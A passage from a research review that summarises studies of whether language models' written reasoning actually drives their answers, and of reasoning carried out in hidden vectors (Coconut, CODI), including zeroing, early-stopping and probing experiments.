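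An investigator could separate the two accounts by combining early steering with the resampling described above. If the steered model wrote different reasoning, and that text alone led an unsteered model to the new decision, the early state could be acting through the reasoning. If the decision flipped while the reasoning stayed the same, the early state would be affecting the decision by another route. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* separates these routes.

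### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models carry out intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of text. In one method, Coconut, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a word. Another, CODI, trains a model to compress written reasoning into such vectors. Researchers know the order of these steps but can't read them as sentences, so they have to use probes and interventions to study them.

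Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested both methods on models with six hidden steps. They set one step at a time to zero and counted how often the answer changed. On school maths problems, the answer changed in 10 to 20 percent of cases or more for several models. On commonsense questions, it changed in mostly under 10 percent. Zeroing the middle steps often had the largest effect. Later steps don't normally receive a vector of zeros, so the unusual input itself may have changed some answers.

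They also stopped the reasoning after each step and had the model answer immediately. On commonsense questions, most correct answers first appeared within the first few steps, while on maths problems new correct answers often kept appearing until the last step. These counts may exaggerate how early the models settled on an answer, because a question counted as solved from the first correct answer, even if the model later gave a different one.

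Changing one step often affected much later steps directly, whereas in models that reasoned in text it usually affected the next step most. An answer readable at step two could therefore still depend on step five, or a late step could depend directly on step one, bypassing the steps between them.

Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently across repeated runs and measured how much each hidden step supported the less likely answer. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, that support was low from the first step, as if the answer were already settled. When they instead read the hidden state through a separate short prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the last step, where support for the less likely one fell sharply.
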